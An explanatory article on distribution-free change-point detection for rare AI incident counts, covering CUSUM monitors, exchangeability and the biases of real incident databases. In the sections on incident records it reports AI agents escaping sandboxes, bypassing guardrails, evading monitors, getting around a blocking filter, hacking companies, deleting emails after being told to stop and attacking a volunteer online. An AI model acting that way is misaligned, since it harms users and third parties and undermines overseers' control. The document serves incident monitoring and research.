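# Distribution-free change-point detection for rare AI misuse and incident counts

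## What does it mean to detect a change in the rate of a rare event?

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to find when the process behind a sequence of observations changes. It began in the 1920s as a way to notice that a factory had started making worse parts, and people now apply it to power networks, internet traffic and inflation figures. Most classical methods are parametric, meaning they assume that the observations follow a specific family of probability distributions, such as the bell curve. Distribution-free methods don't make this assumption. They are most appealing when events are rare and nobody has a trustworthy model of what produces them. Both conditions apply to anyone who counts serious misuse or failures of deployed AI systems to find out whether the underlying risk has changed.

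### A record that is mostly zeros

Suppose a developer runs a chat service and counts, month by month, the incidents in which someone used it to do serious harm. An incident is one event, however many people report it. Here are two years of invented counts:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
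| Year 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

That is eight incidents in 24 months, with none in 17 of those months. Suppose the true rate is one incident every six months through month 18 and five every six months from month 19 onward. The *change point* then falls between months 18 and 19. The counts in this example match the expected numbers exactly, which real counts seldom do.

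Incident counts are hard to interpret until they are divided by *exposure*, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. The result estimates the *rate*, the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, whose starting value is the *baseline*. If the service handles 10 million conversations every month, the baseline is one incident per 60 million conversations, and the rate after the change point is one per 12 million. But if the service had instead grown to 50 million conversations a month in month 19, the same counts would fit an unchanged rate of one per 60 million. The counts alone therefore can't show whether the rate or the exposure increased.

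*Offline* detection searches the complete 24-month record for a point where the months before differ from the months after. In *online* detection, the analyst decides at the end of each month whether to raise an alarm or wait, using only the data so far. In month 19, the online analyst sees only one new incident, the same number as in months 3, 9 and 14.

Ordinary monitoring charts work poorly when many of the counts are zero. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a textbook chapter on statistical process control (charting a process to see whether it is stable), gives the example of 2,193 hospital deliveries, 16 of which involved a dangerous lack of oxygen. When these cases are counted every two weeks, more than half the counts are zero, so the median is zero and the usual check for long runs on one side of the median doesn't work. Counting by quarter would remove most of the zeros, but the chart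 would take longer to show a real deterioration. The chapter's alternative is to record the *gap* between consecutive events, in days or deliveries.

### Why a 5% test does not stay a 5% test

An online analyst who runs a standard significance test each month, and sounds the alarm when the result is significant at the 5% level, becomes more likely to have raised a false alarm the longer the monitoring continues. If nothing has changed, a single test gives a false alarm one time in 20, and each month's test adds another chance of one.

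If each monthly test uses only that month's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ months is $1 - 0.95^n$. This is 46% after one year, 71% after two years and 95% after five. On average, the first false alarm occurs in month 20.

False alarms accumulate more slowly when each test uses the whole accumulated record, because successive tests share most of their data, but they still accumulate. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) pointed out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that if an analyst takes a test designed to be run once on a fixed data set and repeats it as data arrive, it will eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that a running total of pure noise, measured in units of its own standard error, eventually crosses any fixed cutoff. They therefore proposed procedures that use boundaries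 that widen with time to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. In *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, a Bank of England working paper, Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009) describe the corrected tests for a single series as inherently conservative and not very successful in practice at finding breaks. When they monitored British retail price inflation after 2001, the single-series method found nothing, while a method that pooled many component price series pointed to a possible break in 2005, though they did not consider the evidence for it overwhelming.

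### How to judge a monitor

An online monitor tests repeatedly as data arrive, so a single error rate describes it badly. Statisticians usually judge it by two waiting times. A good monitor has a long *average run length*, which is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and a short *detection delay*, which is the time from a real change to the alarm. Requiring stronger evidence before an alarm lengthens both, so any monitor has to trade one against the other.

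A long average run length does not rule out an early false alarm. Suppose a monitor tosses a coin in month 1, raises an alarm on heads, and otherwise waits 2,000 months to raise one. Its average run length is about 1,000 months, but it has a 50% chance of raising a false alarm in the first month. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) give this general warning in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. They also prove that, for their own procedures with average run length $\gamma$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ observations is at most $m/\gamma$. With monthly observations and $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the chance of a false alarm in the first two years is therefore at most 2.4%.

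A stricter standard caps the probability of *ever* giving a false alarm, at 5% for example, however long the monitor runs. This standard suits cases where a false alarm has very serious consequences. *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page* (Aue and Kirch, 2024) reviews work at the border of econometrics and statistics that controls this kind of error instead of the run length.

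Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5% also makes the expected detection delay infinite when both the old and the new distribution are unknown, as Saha and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. The new rate could have been the stable baseline, and under that baseline the monitor must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. So after a change to that rate at any fixed date, there is still some chance that the monitor never raises an alarm, and any chance of an infinite delay makes the expected delay infinite. Researchers who use this standard therefore state how long the delay will be with high probability instead.

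### The running sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM), the method that most later work builds on. Earlier charts based each decision on the latest observation or the last few, while Page's decision rule uses the full history. Aue and Kirch point out that using only the latest observation is closer to spotting outliers than to detecting a change point.

The CUSUM turns each new observation into a score $z_t$, positive if the observation is more typical of the changed process and negative if it is more typical of the old one. It adds the scores up and resets to zero whenever the total would go negative:

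$$T_t = \max(0,\; T_{t-1} + z_t), \qquad T_0 = 0.$$

The alarm sounds when $T_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. The reset is there because nobody knows when the change happened. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show that $T_t$ equals the largest sum of scores from any past date to the present, or zero if every such sum is negative. The recursion therefore searches all possible change points while storing only one number. In the classical version, the score is the log-likelihood ratio, $z_t = \log\,[f_1(x_t)/f_0(x_t)]$, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ give the probability of the observation $x_t$ before and after the change. According to Wang and Xie, to work well the method needs a score that is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it.

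A crude score, the month's count minus 0.5, is enough for the invented record. (Designs for Poisson and yes-or-no data derive the score from the model.) The crude score averages $-1/3$ before the change and $+1/3$ after. Through month 18 the sum stays at zero, except that it rises to 0.5 in each of the three months with an incident. From month 19 to month 24 it is 0.5, 0, 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A threshold of 2 therefore gives an alarm in month 24, after six months and five incidents at the new rate.

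Whether 2 is a sensible threshold depends on how often chance alone would carry the sum that high, and to calculate that one needs a probability model for the counts. The standard choice is the *Poisson* model, which describes events that occur independently of one another at a constant rate. With a mean of 1/6 per month, it gives no incident in 85% of months, one in 14%, and two or more in about 1.2%. Under this model, with a mean of 5/6 after the change and the sum at zero when the change comes, the two waiting times are:

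| Alarm rule | Average run length | Average detection delay | Alarm in the invented record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM reaches 1.5 | 66 months | 4.2 months | month 21 |
| CUSUM reaches 2 | 205 months | 5.7 months | month 24 |
| CUSUM reaches 3 | about 1,360 months | 8.6 months | none by month 24 |
| Any single month with 3 or more incidents | about 1,470 months | 19.1 months | none by month 24 |

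Doubling the threshold from 1.5 to 3 roughly doubles the delay and multiplies the average run length by 20. This agrees with the general theory that Wang and Xie set out for the likelihood-ratio CUSUM, in which the run length grows exponentially with the threshold and the delay grows only in proportion to it. The rule in the last row, which uses one month at a time instead of the accumulated history, gives false alarms about as rarely as the CUSUM with threshold 3 but takes more than twice as long to detect a fivefold rise.

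Even though the average time to a false alarm is 205 months, or 17 years, this CUSUM has roughly a one in nine chance of raising one in the first two years, because its false alarms arrive at nearly random times.

### When the counts are not Poisson

All those run lengths assume the Poisson model, in which the variance of the counts equals their mean. Counts that vary more than this are *overdispersed*, usually because events come in clusters, as when one person publishes a way around a safeguard and several others use it the same week.

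Suppose a service has the same baseline mean of 1/6 incidents per month, but the incidents come in pairs, so that each month has a 1/12 chance of two incidents and otherwise has none. The average run length of the CUSUM with threshold 2 is then 64 months instead of 205. False alarms come about three times as often as the developer planned for, even though the incident rate and the monitor's calculation are unchanged. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) makes the general point that the stated run length or false-alarm probability is no longer reliable if the distributional assumption fails.

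An analyst with plentiful data could check the assumption, but the first 18 months of the invented record contain only 15 zeros and three ones, which many distributions could easily produce.

### What "distribution-free" promises

A distribution-free method gives a guarantee about false alarms that does not depend on the distribution of the data. For an online monitor that sounds its alarm at time $\tau$, the promise can take this form:

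$$\mathbb{E}_P[\tau] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every distribution } P,$$

where the expectation assumes that no change ever happens and that every observation comes independently from the same $P$. The distribution may be Poisson, clustered or something nobody has named.

The older literature on control charts uses "distribution-free" a little differently. For Chakraborti, Eryilmaz and Human (2009), a chart is distribution-free if its run length, while the process is stable, has the same distribution for every *continuous* distribution of the data. Monthly incident counts are not continuous, and 17 of the 24 values in the invented record are tied at zero. A method that ranks observations needs a rule for ties. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews methods that break them with random numbers.

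The remaining assumption is that the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This is slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution, which are always exchangeable. In an offline analysis, if nothing changed and the months are exchangeable, the 24 counts are equally likely to appear in any of 2,422,728 distinct orders. In 55,512 of those, or 2.3%, the last six months contain five or more incidents, as they did here. This calculation uses no Poisson model, and the month with two incidents is shuffled like any other. It does require that somebody picked out "the last six months" before seeing the data. Choosing the split because it looks suspicious amounts to running many tests and keeping the best one.

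Exchangeability can fail without any change in the risk per conversation. If use of the service grows, later months tend to have more incidents, and a distribution-free test may correctly detect that the months are not exchangeable even though the rate per conversation stays constant. Clusters of incidents that span several months also break exchangeability. For example, a wave of copycat misuse across three neighbouring months makes those months alike because of their position in the sequence. A pair of linked incidents within one month does not break exchangeability, since it only affects the size of the monthly counts.

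Some methods don't assume independence but need other assumptions instead. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, monitored a basketball team's winning and losing margins without assuming that games were independent or identically distributed. They still had to assume that no margin exceeded 80 points and specify in advance a baseline average margin of $-1$ or worse before the team improved.

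The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that a monitor will catch a real change. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it under every distribution. Vovk calls control of false alarms validity and the ability to detect real changes efficiency. The methods he reviews are automatically valid, but their efficiency depends on how well the analyst has designed the bet against "no change". Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct an example in which an established distribution-free method keeps its false-alarm guarantee, but its delay in detecting a change grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period before it. In that situation, a service with five good years before a change would wait much longer for a warning than one with a single good year.

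There is reason to expect distribution-free methods to lose some sensitivity in general. Wang and Xie remark that non-parametric procedures are unnecessary, and may do worse than parametric ones, when an analyst can specify the distributions reasonably well. Chakraborti and Graham (2019) favour distribution-free charts, but say in *Nonparametric (Distribution-free) control charts* that these charts generally need more data because they assume no specific model. This hardly matters for a factory that measures a thousand parts a day. It matters more for a developer with eight incidents in two years, who has too little data to check the Poisson model and also very little for a method that does without it. It is therefore unclear whether removing the model helps when events are few and the model is doubtful.

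## What do counts of AI misuse and incidents record?

The invented record of eight incidents in two years is tidier than any real one because every entry is a separate event with a correct date, and the developer knows how many conversations took place. People who count real AI incidents mostly work from reports, which arrive late, repeat one another and depend on who was looking for incidents. As of late 2026, some of these records gain a few dozen entries a month and others more than a million a year, and a jump in one may not appear in the others.

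### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that its editors build largely from press reports, with help from readers who submit cases. It accepts any event in which someone alleges that an AI system contributed to harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. By contrast, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU AI Act require actual harm and exclude near misses.

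The AI Incident Database numbers each incident and each report about it. In late September 2026 the newest entries on its front page were incident 1697 and report 7977, or nearly five reports per incident. Editors add entries continuously, and the pace has risen. The database gained just over sixty incidents in June and July 2025 (roughly 30 a month), 109 from February to April 2026 (roughly 36 a month) and 148 from May to July (roughly 49 a month). These counts have no denominator, because nobody knows how much AI use produced the incidents.

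The numerator has problems too. Daniel Atherton, who writes the database's periodic summaries, tells readers not to treat concentrations of entries as measures of how often harm occurred. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that many entries come from working through older reporting. In the list for May to July, for example, only 41 of the 122 incidents (numbered 1471 to 1592) have an incident date within those three months.

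The OECD runs a larger monitor that draws on Event Registry, a news-aggregation service. Each entry is an incident or a hazard (something that could have caused harm) and may rest on one article or many. The OECD listed some 18,700 entries by about the start of November 2026. This monitor does have a denominator, all AI news, and incidents have become a smaller share of that coverage even while attracting more attention. The falling share is weak evidence about the risk per use, because the number of articles about AI can grow for reasons unrelated to how many people use it.

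The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to rate reports from the AI Incident Database for severity, cause and type of risk. Because it collects no incidents of its own, agreement between the two records is not independent confirmation. The severity ratings are also unreliable. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers rated ten incidents separately. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched the reviewers' eventual consensus at least that well, but the reviewers' own agreement was too low for this to show that the models are reliable. Anyone who monitors only the severe incidents therefore depends on a classification that two experts would often disagree about.

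### Posts about misbehaving agents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British research organisation, looks for incidents that never reach the news. Its Loss of Control Observatory searches X for posts in which users share screenshots or transcripts of an AI system misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The paper defines *scheming* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or deployers want. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or misaligned without being both, so an agent that openly ignores an order to stop can qualify.

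The screening has four steps:

1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model, under instructions to keep anything borderline, cut these to 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images and scored each post out of 9. A score of 5 means clear evidence that looks more like misalignment or covertness than like a mundane error, although the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
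4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

Two experts scored 52 posts by hand to test the third step. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on the same kind of scale that MIT used, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. So the model scored posts about as reliably as a person would. But the pipeline keeps only one incident for about every 4,900 posts collected, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. A slightly stricter or more lenient scorer could therefore change the total a lot.

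The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, which ended on 12 March. The Observatory has continued to publish figures. A Chinese news item, Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives 158 incidents for June 2026, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far. July's count was nearly double June's but slightly below the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March. An analyst would need to know that the search terms, scoring model and merging rules had stayed the same throughout before reading these numbers as a fall and a recovery.

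The Observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July, while the news-based AI Incident Database added only 11 from May through July in its closest category, agentic systems and cybersecurity.

### Developers' own figures and the reporting laws

Developers see far more misuse than journalists or users of X do, and they publish a little of what they see. Some report how many accounts they have banned for misuse, but this doesn't show how many people or incidents were involved, because one person may open ten accounts and one account may cause a hundred incidents. Child-safety figures are more complete. US companies send reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, the national clearinghouse run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC, reports linked to generative AI numbered 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million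 in 2025. These can be compared with the total number of CyberTipline reports, which NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives as 21.3 million for 2025, but that total again counts reports rather than AI use.

The largest new source is internal monitoring. Sources told the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which the companies' models took steps that evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026). These included escaping sandboxes (closed test environments), bypassing guardrails and trying to evade monitors. The total includes tests and real use, as well as failed and successful attempts. Some of the tests were red-teaming, in which the company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm.

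Developers do know the exposure in tests. Mills reports that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and that Anthropic published a true rate for its Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. The task was impossible without escaping, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. It would still be worth tracking over time if Anthropic repeated the experiment on each model.

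Mandatory reports ought to be the cleanest record, because a law fixes the definition and the deadline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

- death or injury resulting from access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
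- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition with a 72-hour deadline. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027.

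Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider has between 2 and 15 days to report a "serious incident", depending on the harm. This duty covers high-risk systems and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems. A usable European series of counts is unlikely to begin before those rules apply. In California, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027, so the law had not required any public count by late 2026.

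### Which series are still sparse

| Record | One entry | Updated | Denominator | Recent volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | one event, with its reports attached | continuously | none | 148 in May to July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | one event in the news | continuously | all AI news | about 18,700 in total |
| MIT tracker | an AI Incident Database entry, with ratings | follows the database | none | same events |
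| Loss of Control Observatory | one incident, after merging posts | monthly figures | related posts on X | 306 in July 2026 |
| AI-related CyberTipline reports | one report | yearly | all CyberTipline reports | 1.5 million in 2025 |
| SB 53 reports | one critical safety incident | yearly, from 2027 | none | no public series yet |
| Developers' internal monitoring | one flagged episode | continuously, mostly unpublished | test runs | tens of thousands in recent months |

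When a monthly count is 306 incidents, or tens of thousands, the difficulty is knowing what changed the count, not dealing with a record that is mostly zeros.

The data become sparse again when the count is restricted to serious incidents. Among the Observatory's 698 incidents, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A monitor restricted to scores of 7 and above would have had 30 incidents in five months. The score is only a rough guide to seriousness because it also measures the strength of the evidence. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents.

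Break-ins at outside organisations are rarer still in the public record. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Anthropic systems under test had hacked into three companies earlier in the year. A few days later, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had documented 19 actions by two models. The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI harm, but even its categories contain few incidents. Atherton's list for May to July has 11 incidents in which chatbots had some connection to self-harm, violence or other personal danger, and five of economic harm. If these counts were split by week or by company, most of them would be zero.

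### How a count can move when the rate of harm does not

The simplest cause of a rising incident count is growth in use, which is hard to measure outside a laboratory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used the number of posts as a stand-in for use. Over the five months they studied, posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3-fold. If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, the last month would have had about 111 incidents instead of 319.

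That comparison rules out a general rise in chatter as the whole explanation. It doesn't establish that AI systems became more inclined to scheme, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They allow that people may have used more agents, or paid more attention to good evidence of scheming. Greater use of agents seems especially hard to dismiss, because an agent that can delete files or send email has more ways to misbehave than a chatbot, and the use of agents could easily have grown faster than the number of posts about AI.

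Delays in recording incidents distort counts differently depending on which date the analyst uses. If incidents are counted by the date they were entered, old events look new. A Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife, and the AI Incident Database added the case in September 2026, nearly four years after the local news reported his arrest. If incidents are counted by the date they happened, the counts for the latest months are always too low, because many incidents have not been entered yet. In February 2026 an agent built on OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, went on deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop. The Observatory had an incident matching this description in its data by 12 March, but the AI Incident Database did not enter it until after the end of April, so a count of that database's February incidents made in April would have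 missed it.

Attention affects the counts at least as much. News databases inherit the preferences of the press, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect to favour incidents that are novel, emotive or fatal over technical ones. The attention of the people who compile the record also matters. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched that country's media backwards in time. As a result, about 15 of the 148 entries for May to July came from Kosovo, seven of them for events before May. Atherton's similar searches of Balkan news sources in the previous quarter had produced entries for events as far back as 2023. A change-point test on the monthly number of new entries could correctly detect changes caused by these searches.

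One disclosure can also prompt others. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a system it was testing had broken out and hacked another company. Just over a week later, Anthropic announced its three intrusions, which had gone undetected when they happened, and two independent testers reported further cases within days of that. The first announcement probably led others to search their logs. If so, the burst of reports in July and August reflects when they searched rather than when the incidents happened.

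The best-documented jump of this kind is in the CyberTipline figures. AI-related reports rose 22-fold between 2024 and 2025, to 1.5 million, and 1.1 million of those came from Amazon. According to NCMEC, Amazon's reports concerned possible abuse material in data sets for training AI and included no actionable information about offenders or victims. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) explained that Amazon's system had been automatically matching files against a database of known images, not detecting AI-generated ones. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated material, though for some months newspapers treated the increase as a wave of AI-generated abuse images.

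Two decisions at Amazon led to the jump. The company opened a channel for such reports in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. It also set a detection threshold that a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) called intentionally over-inclusive. The spokesperson said that the threshold produced a high percentage of false positives. Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports about images and videos from the public web in 2025, and after human review it judged all but about 4,400 of them (99.60%) to be false positives.

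Without Amazon, AI-related reports still rose about sixfold, from 67,000 to roughly 400,000. Part of that rise may well be a real increase in abuse. But the category closest to what most readers would imagine, users who generated or possessed AI-made material, accounts for a little over 7,000 reports, about one in 200 of the headline total. Any sensible test would have correctly found a change in 2025, but no statistical method could have recovered this breakdown from the yearly totals.

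A new legal duty to report can change counts as a new channel does, but its start date is public in advance. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports that nobody previously had to send to the state. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the act tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Under the final definition, a single injury can be enough, so the same year of events would produce different counts under the two versions.

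Improved detection can raise a count even when the law has not changed. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. If a developer built a monitor that also caught those incidents, its automated count would rise by about 60% even though its service was no less reliable.

Duplicates inflate a count when a story spreads. The Observatory's 895 qualifying posts described 698 incidents, so 22% of the posts were repeats. The researchers grouped posts with similar meaning, then merged groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days if their wording was close enough, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. They acknowledge that this method can both merge separate incidents and miss duplicates. For example, if the same coding assistant deleted two people's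 files in the same month and they described it in similar words, the two cases might be counted as one incident. In an extreme case of merging, the OECD's monitor records the Observatory's July total of more than 300 incidents as a single incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

Finally, the categories may change between summaries. Atherton's summary for February to April listed seven incidents under agentic and workflow failures and five under cybersecurity. The next summary combined the two categories and listed 11 incidents. A reader who tracked only the word "agentic" would see a rise from 7 to 11, even though the total for the two categories fell from 12 to 11.

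### One cause, many events

Even in a perfect count, free of duplicates and delay, the events would not be independent. One campaign, one popular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) or one faulty software release can produce many incidents within days. Seven of the Kosovo entries, for example, describe separate AI-generated or manipulated images and videos that appeared between 5 and 16 May 2026, in the weeks before the vote on 7 June. They are in the database because of Atherton's search, but they probably happened close together because of the election.

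AI agents can produce very large clusters of events. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents hit a United Nations trade-data site more than 16,000 times between April and June 2026 and got around a filter that was blocking them. These hits could count as more than 16,000 events, as one, or as some number in between if several separate training runs were responsible. Hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board in the July break-in targeting the AI company Hugging Face, and people call it one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count incidents when the same failure recurs or one model harms many people.

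The choice has a large effect on how much a count varies. Suppose that causes (campaigns, jailbreaks, faulty releases) arise independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a month, and that each produces $N$ incidents in the month it arises, where $N$ varies from cause to cause. The monthly count then has

$$\text{mean} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[N], \qquad \text{variance} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[N^2].$$

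If every cause produces exactly one incident, the mean and variance of the monthly count are equal, as in the Poisson model. If instead one cause arises each month on average, and each has a 90% chance of producing one incident and a 10% chance of producing 11, the mean is 2 incidents a month but the variance is 13. In about one month in ten, at least one cause produces 11 incidents, so the count is 11 or more. Under a Poisson model with the same mean, a count that high would occur less than once in 100,000 months. A developer who saw it would probably conclude that the service had become more dangerous, even though the rate at which causes arise had not changed.

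This example suits a distribution-free method because each cluster begins and ends within one month. Real clusters often last longer, and the months are then no longer exchangeable. The visits to the United Nations site continued for three months, and a jailbreak may keep working until the developer finds and fixes it. With longer counting periods, more of these clusters would fall within a single period, but a developer who counts by quarter has only eight observations in two years.

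## What goes wrong when a parametric model is fitted to few events?

Eight quarterly counts are far too few for a developer to learn the shape of their distribution, so a parametric method assumes the shape. Under the Poisson model, the mean determines the probability of every possible count, so a handful of incidents is enough to set up a monitor. But whether the monitor works as designed depends heavily on how well the developer knows the baseline.

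### Scoring counts

The crude CUSUM score used earlier, the month's count minus 0.5, is close to the score that the Poisson model prescribes. Suppose month $t$ has exposure $n_t$ and $x_t$ incidents, and the rate changes from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_1$. The log-likelihood ratio is

$$z_t = x_t \log\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} - n_t(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0).$$

In the invented record, the rate rises from 1/6 to 5/6 of an incident per month, so each incident adds $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ to the running sum and each month subtracts 0.67. Dividing each month's contribution by 1.61 gives that month's count minus 0.41.

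The exposure term is an advantage of the parametric approach. If the service had grown to 50 million conversations a month in month 19, the monthly subtraction would have risen from 0.67 to 3.33, and the sum would have correctly stayed at zero throughout the five incidents that followed.

The *Bernoulli* CUSUM treats each conversation as a separate yes-or-no trial, with incident probability $p_0$ before the change and $p_1$ after it. An incident adds $\log(p_1/p_0)$, and a conversation without one adds $\log[(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)]$, which is slightly negative. With $p_0$ at one in 60 million and $p_1$ at one in 12 million, an incident again adds 1.61, and ten million conversations without an incident together subtract 0.67. For events this rare, the Bernoulli CUSUM is practically the same as the Poisson CUSUM, but updated after every conversation instead of every month.

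Hospitals use the Bernoulli version to monitor surgery. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes software in which the user specifies a baseline probability and either a target probability or an odds ratio, such as 2. Alternatively, the user can supply a regression model that gives each patient a baseline risk. A developer could do the same for conversations, for example by assigning a higher baseline risk to sessions in which an agent can delete files than to ordinary chat.

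The case for the CUSUM rests on two theorems. Lorden (1971) judged monitors by their worst expected detection delay across all possible change dates and prior histories. He showed that the largest fraction by which any monitor could shorten the CUSUM's delay shrinks to zero as the required average run length grows. Moustakides (1986) proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. Even when these assumptions hold, the best monitor depends on the criterion. *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* reports that other scores do better than the likelihood-ratio formula when the criterion is average delay after a long stable period.

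### Scoring gaps

A chart of gaps needs no months at all. If every conversation carries the same small risk $p_0$, the number of conversations from one incident to the next follows a *geometric* distribution. Measured in continuous time, the gap follows an *exponential* distribution. An analyst looking for an increase in the rate raises an alarm when a gap is suspiciously short, at most

$$n = \frac{\log(1-\alpha)}{\log(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{\alpha}{p_0},$$

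where $\alpha$ is the chance that any one gap gives a false alarm. The average run length is then $1/\alpha$, counted in incidents.

The gap chart's run length is counted in incidents. Researchers often set it at 200, which takes a century at one incident every six months. To match the 205-month run length of the CUSUM with threshold 2, the gap chart needs an average of 34 incidents between false alarms. It then sounds an alarm only when two incidents fall within about 5.4 days, or 1.8 million conversations, of each other. After a fivefold rise in the incident rate, it takes about seven incidents, or nearly nine months, to sound an alarm, compared with 5.7 months for the CUSUM.

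A single gap between incidents carries little information. In *Negative Binomial charts for monitoring high-quality processes*, Albers quantifies the gain from waiting for several. His chart measures the exposure needed to accumulate $r$ incidents and gives an alarm if that exposure is too small. If the average run length is 200 incidents at the baseline rate and the rate then doubles, the average wait for an alarm falls to 100 incidents with $r = 1$, 36 with $r = 3$, and 22 with $r = 5$. For small and moderate increases, a CUSUM of exponential gaps is better still, according to the comparisons that Fang, Khoo and Lee (2013) review in *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring*.

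All these gap charts assume that one incident does not make another more likely. SAS's *The RAREEVENTS Procedure*, the manual for a commercial charting tool, warns against using them for clustered events such as cases of a contagious disease. If gaps are measured in days, it also requires the opportunity for an event to stay roughly constant, and it recommends counting opportunities instead, such as the number of operations between infections. Neither unit corrects for a wave of copycat misuse, because each incident still makes others more likely.

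### When the baseline is a guess

Suppose the rate in the first 18 months of the invented record had continued through month 24, giving four incidents in two years. The natural estimate is 1/6 of an incident per month. But under the Poisson model, the exact 95% confidence interval for the expected two-year count runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the upper limit is about nine times the lower.

A developer who takes the estimate at face value would choose the CUSUM with the crude score and a threshold of 2, expecting a false alarm every 205 months. Here is how that monitor would really behave if the true baseline lay at either end of the interval:

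| True expected incidents in 24 months | Average run length | Average delay after a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 9,200 months | 88 months |
| 4 | 205 months | 5.7 months |
| 10.2 | 19 months | 2.0 months |

If the true baseline were at the top of the interval, the developer would investigate a false alarm every year and a half. If it were at the bottom, false alarms would almost never happen, but the monitor would take more than seven years to detect a fivefold rise in risk. The developer could not tell from the first two years of data which case applied.

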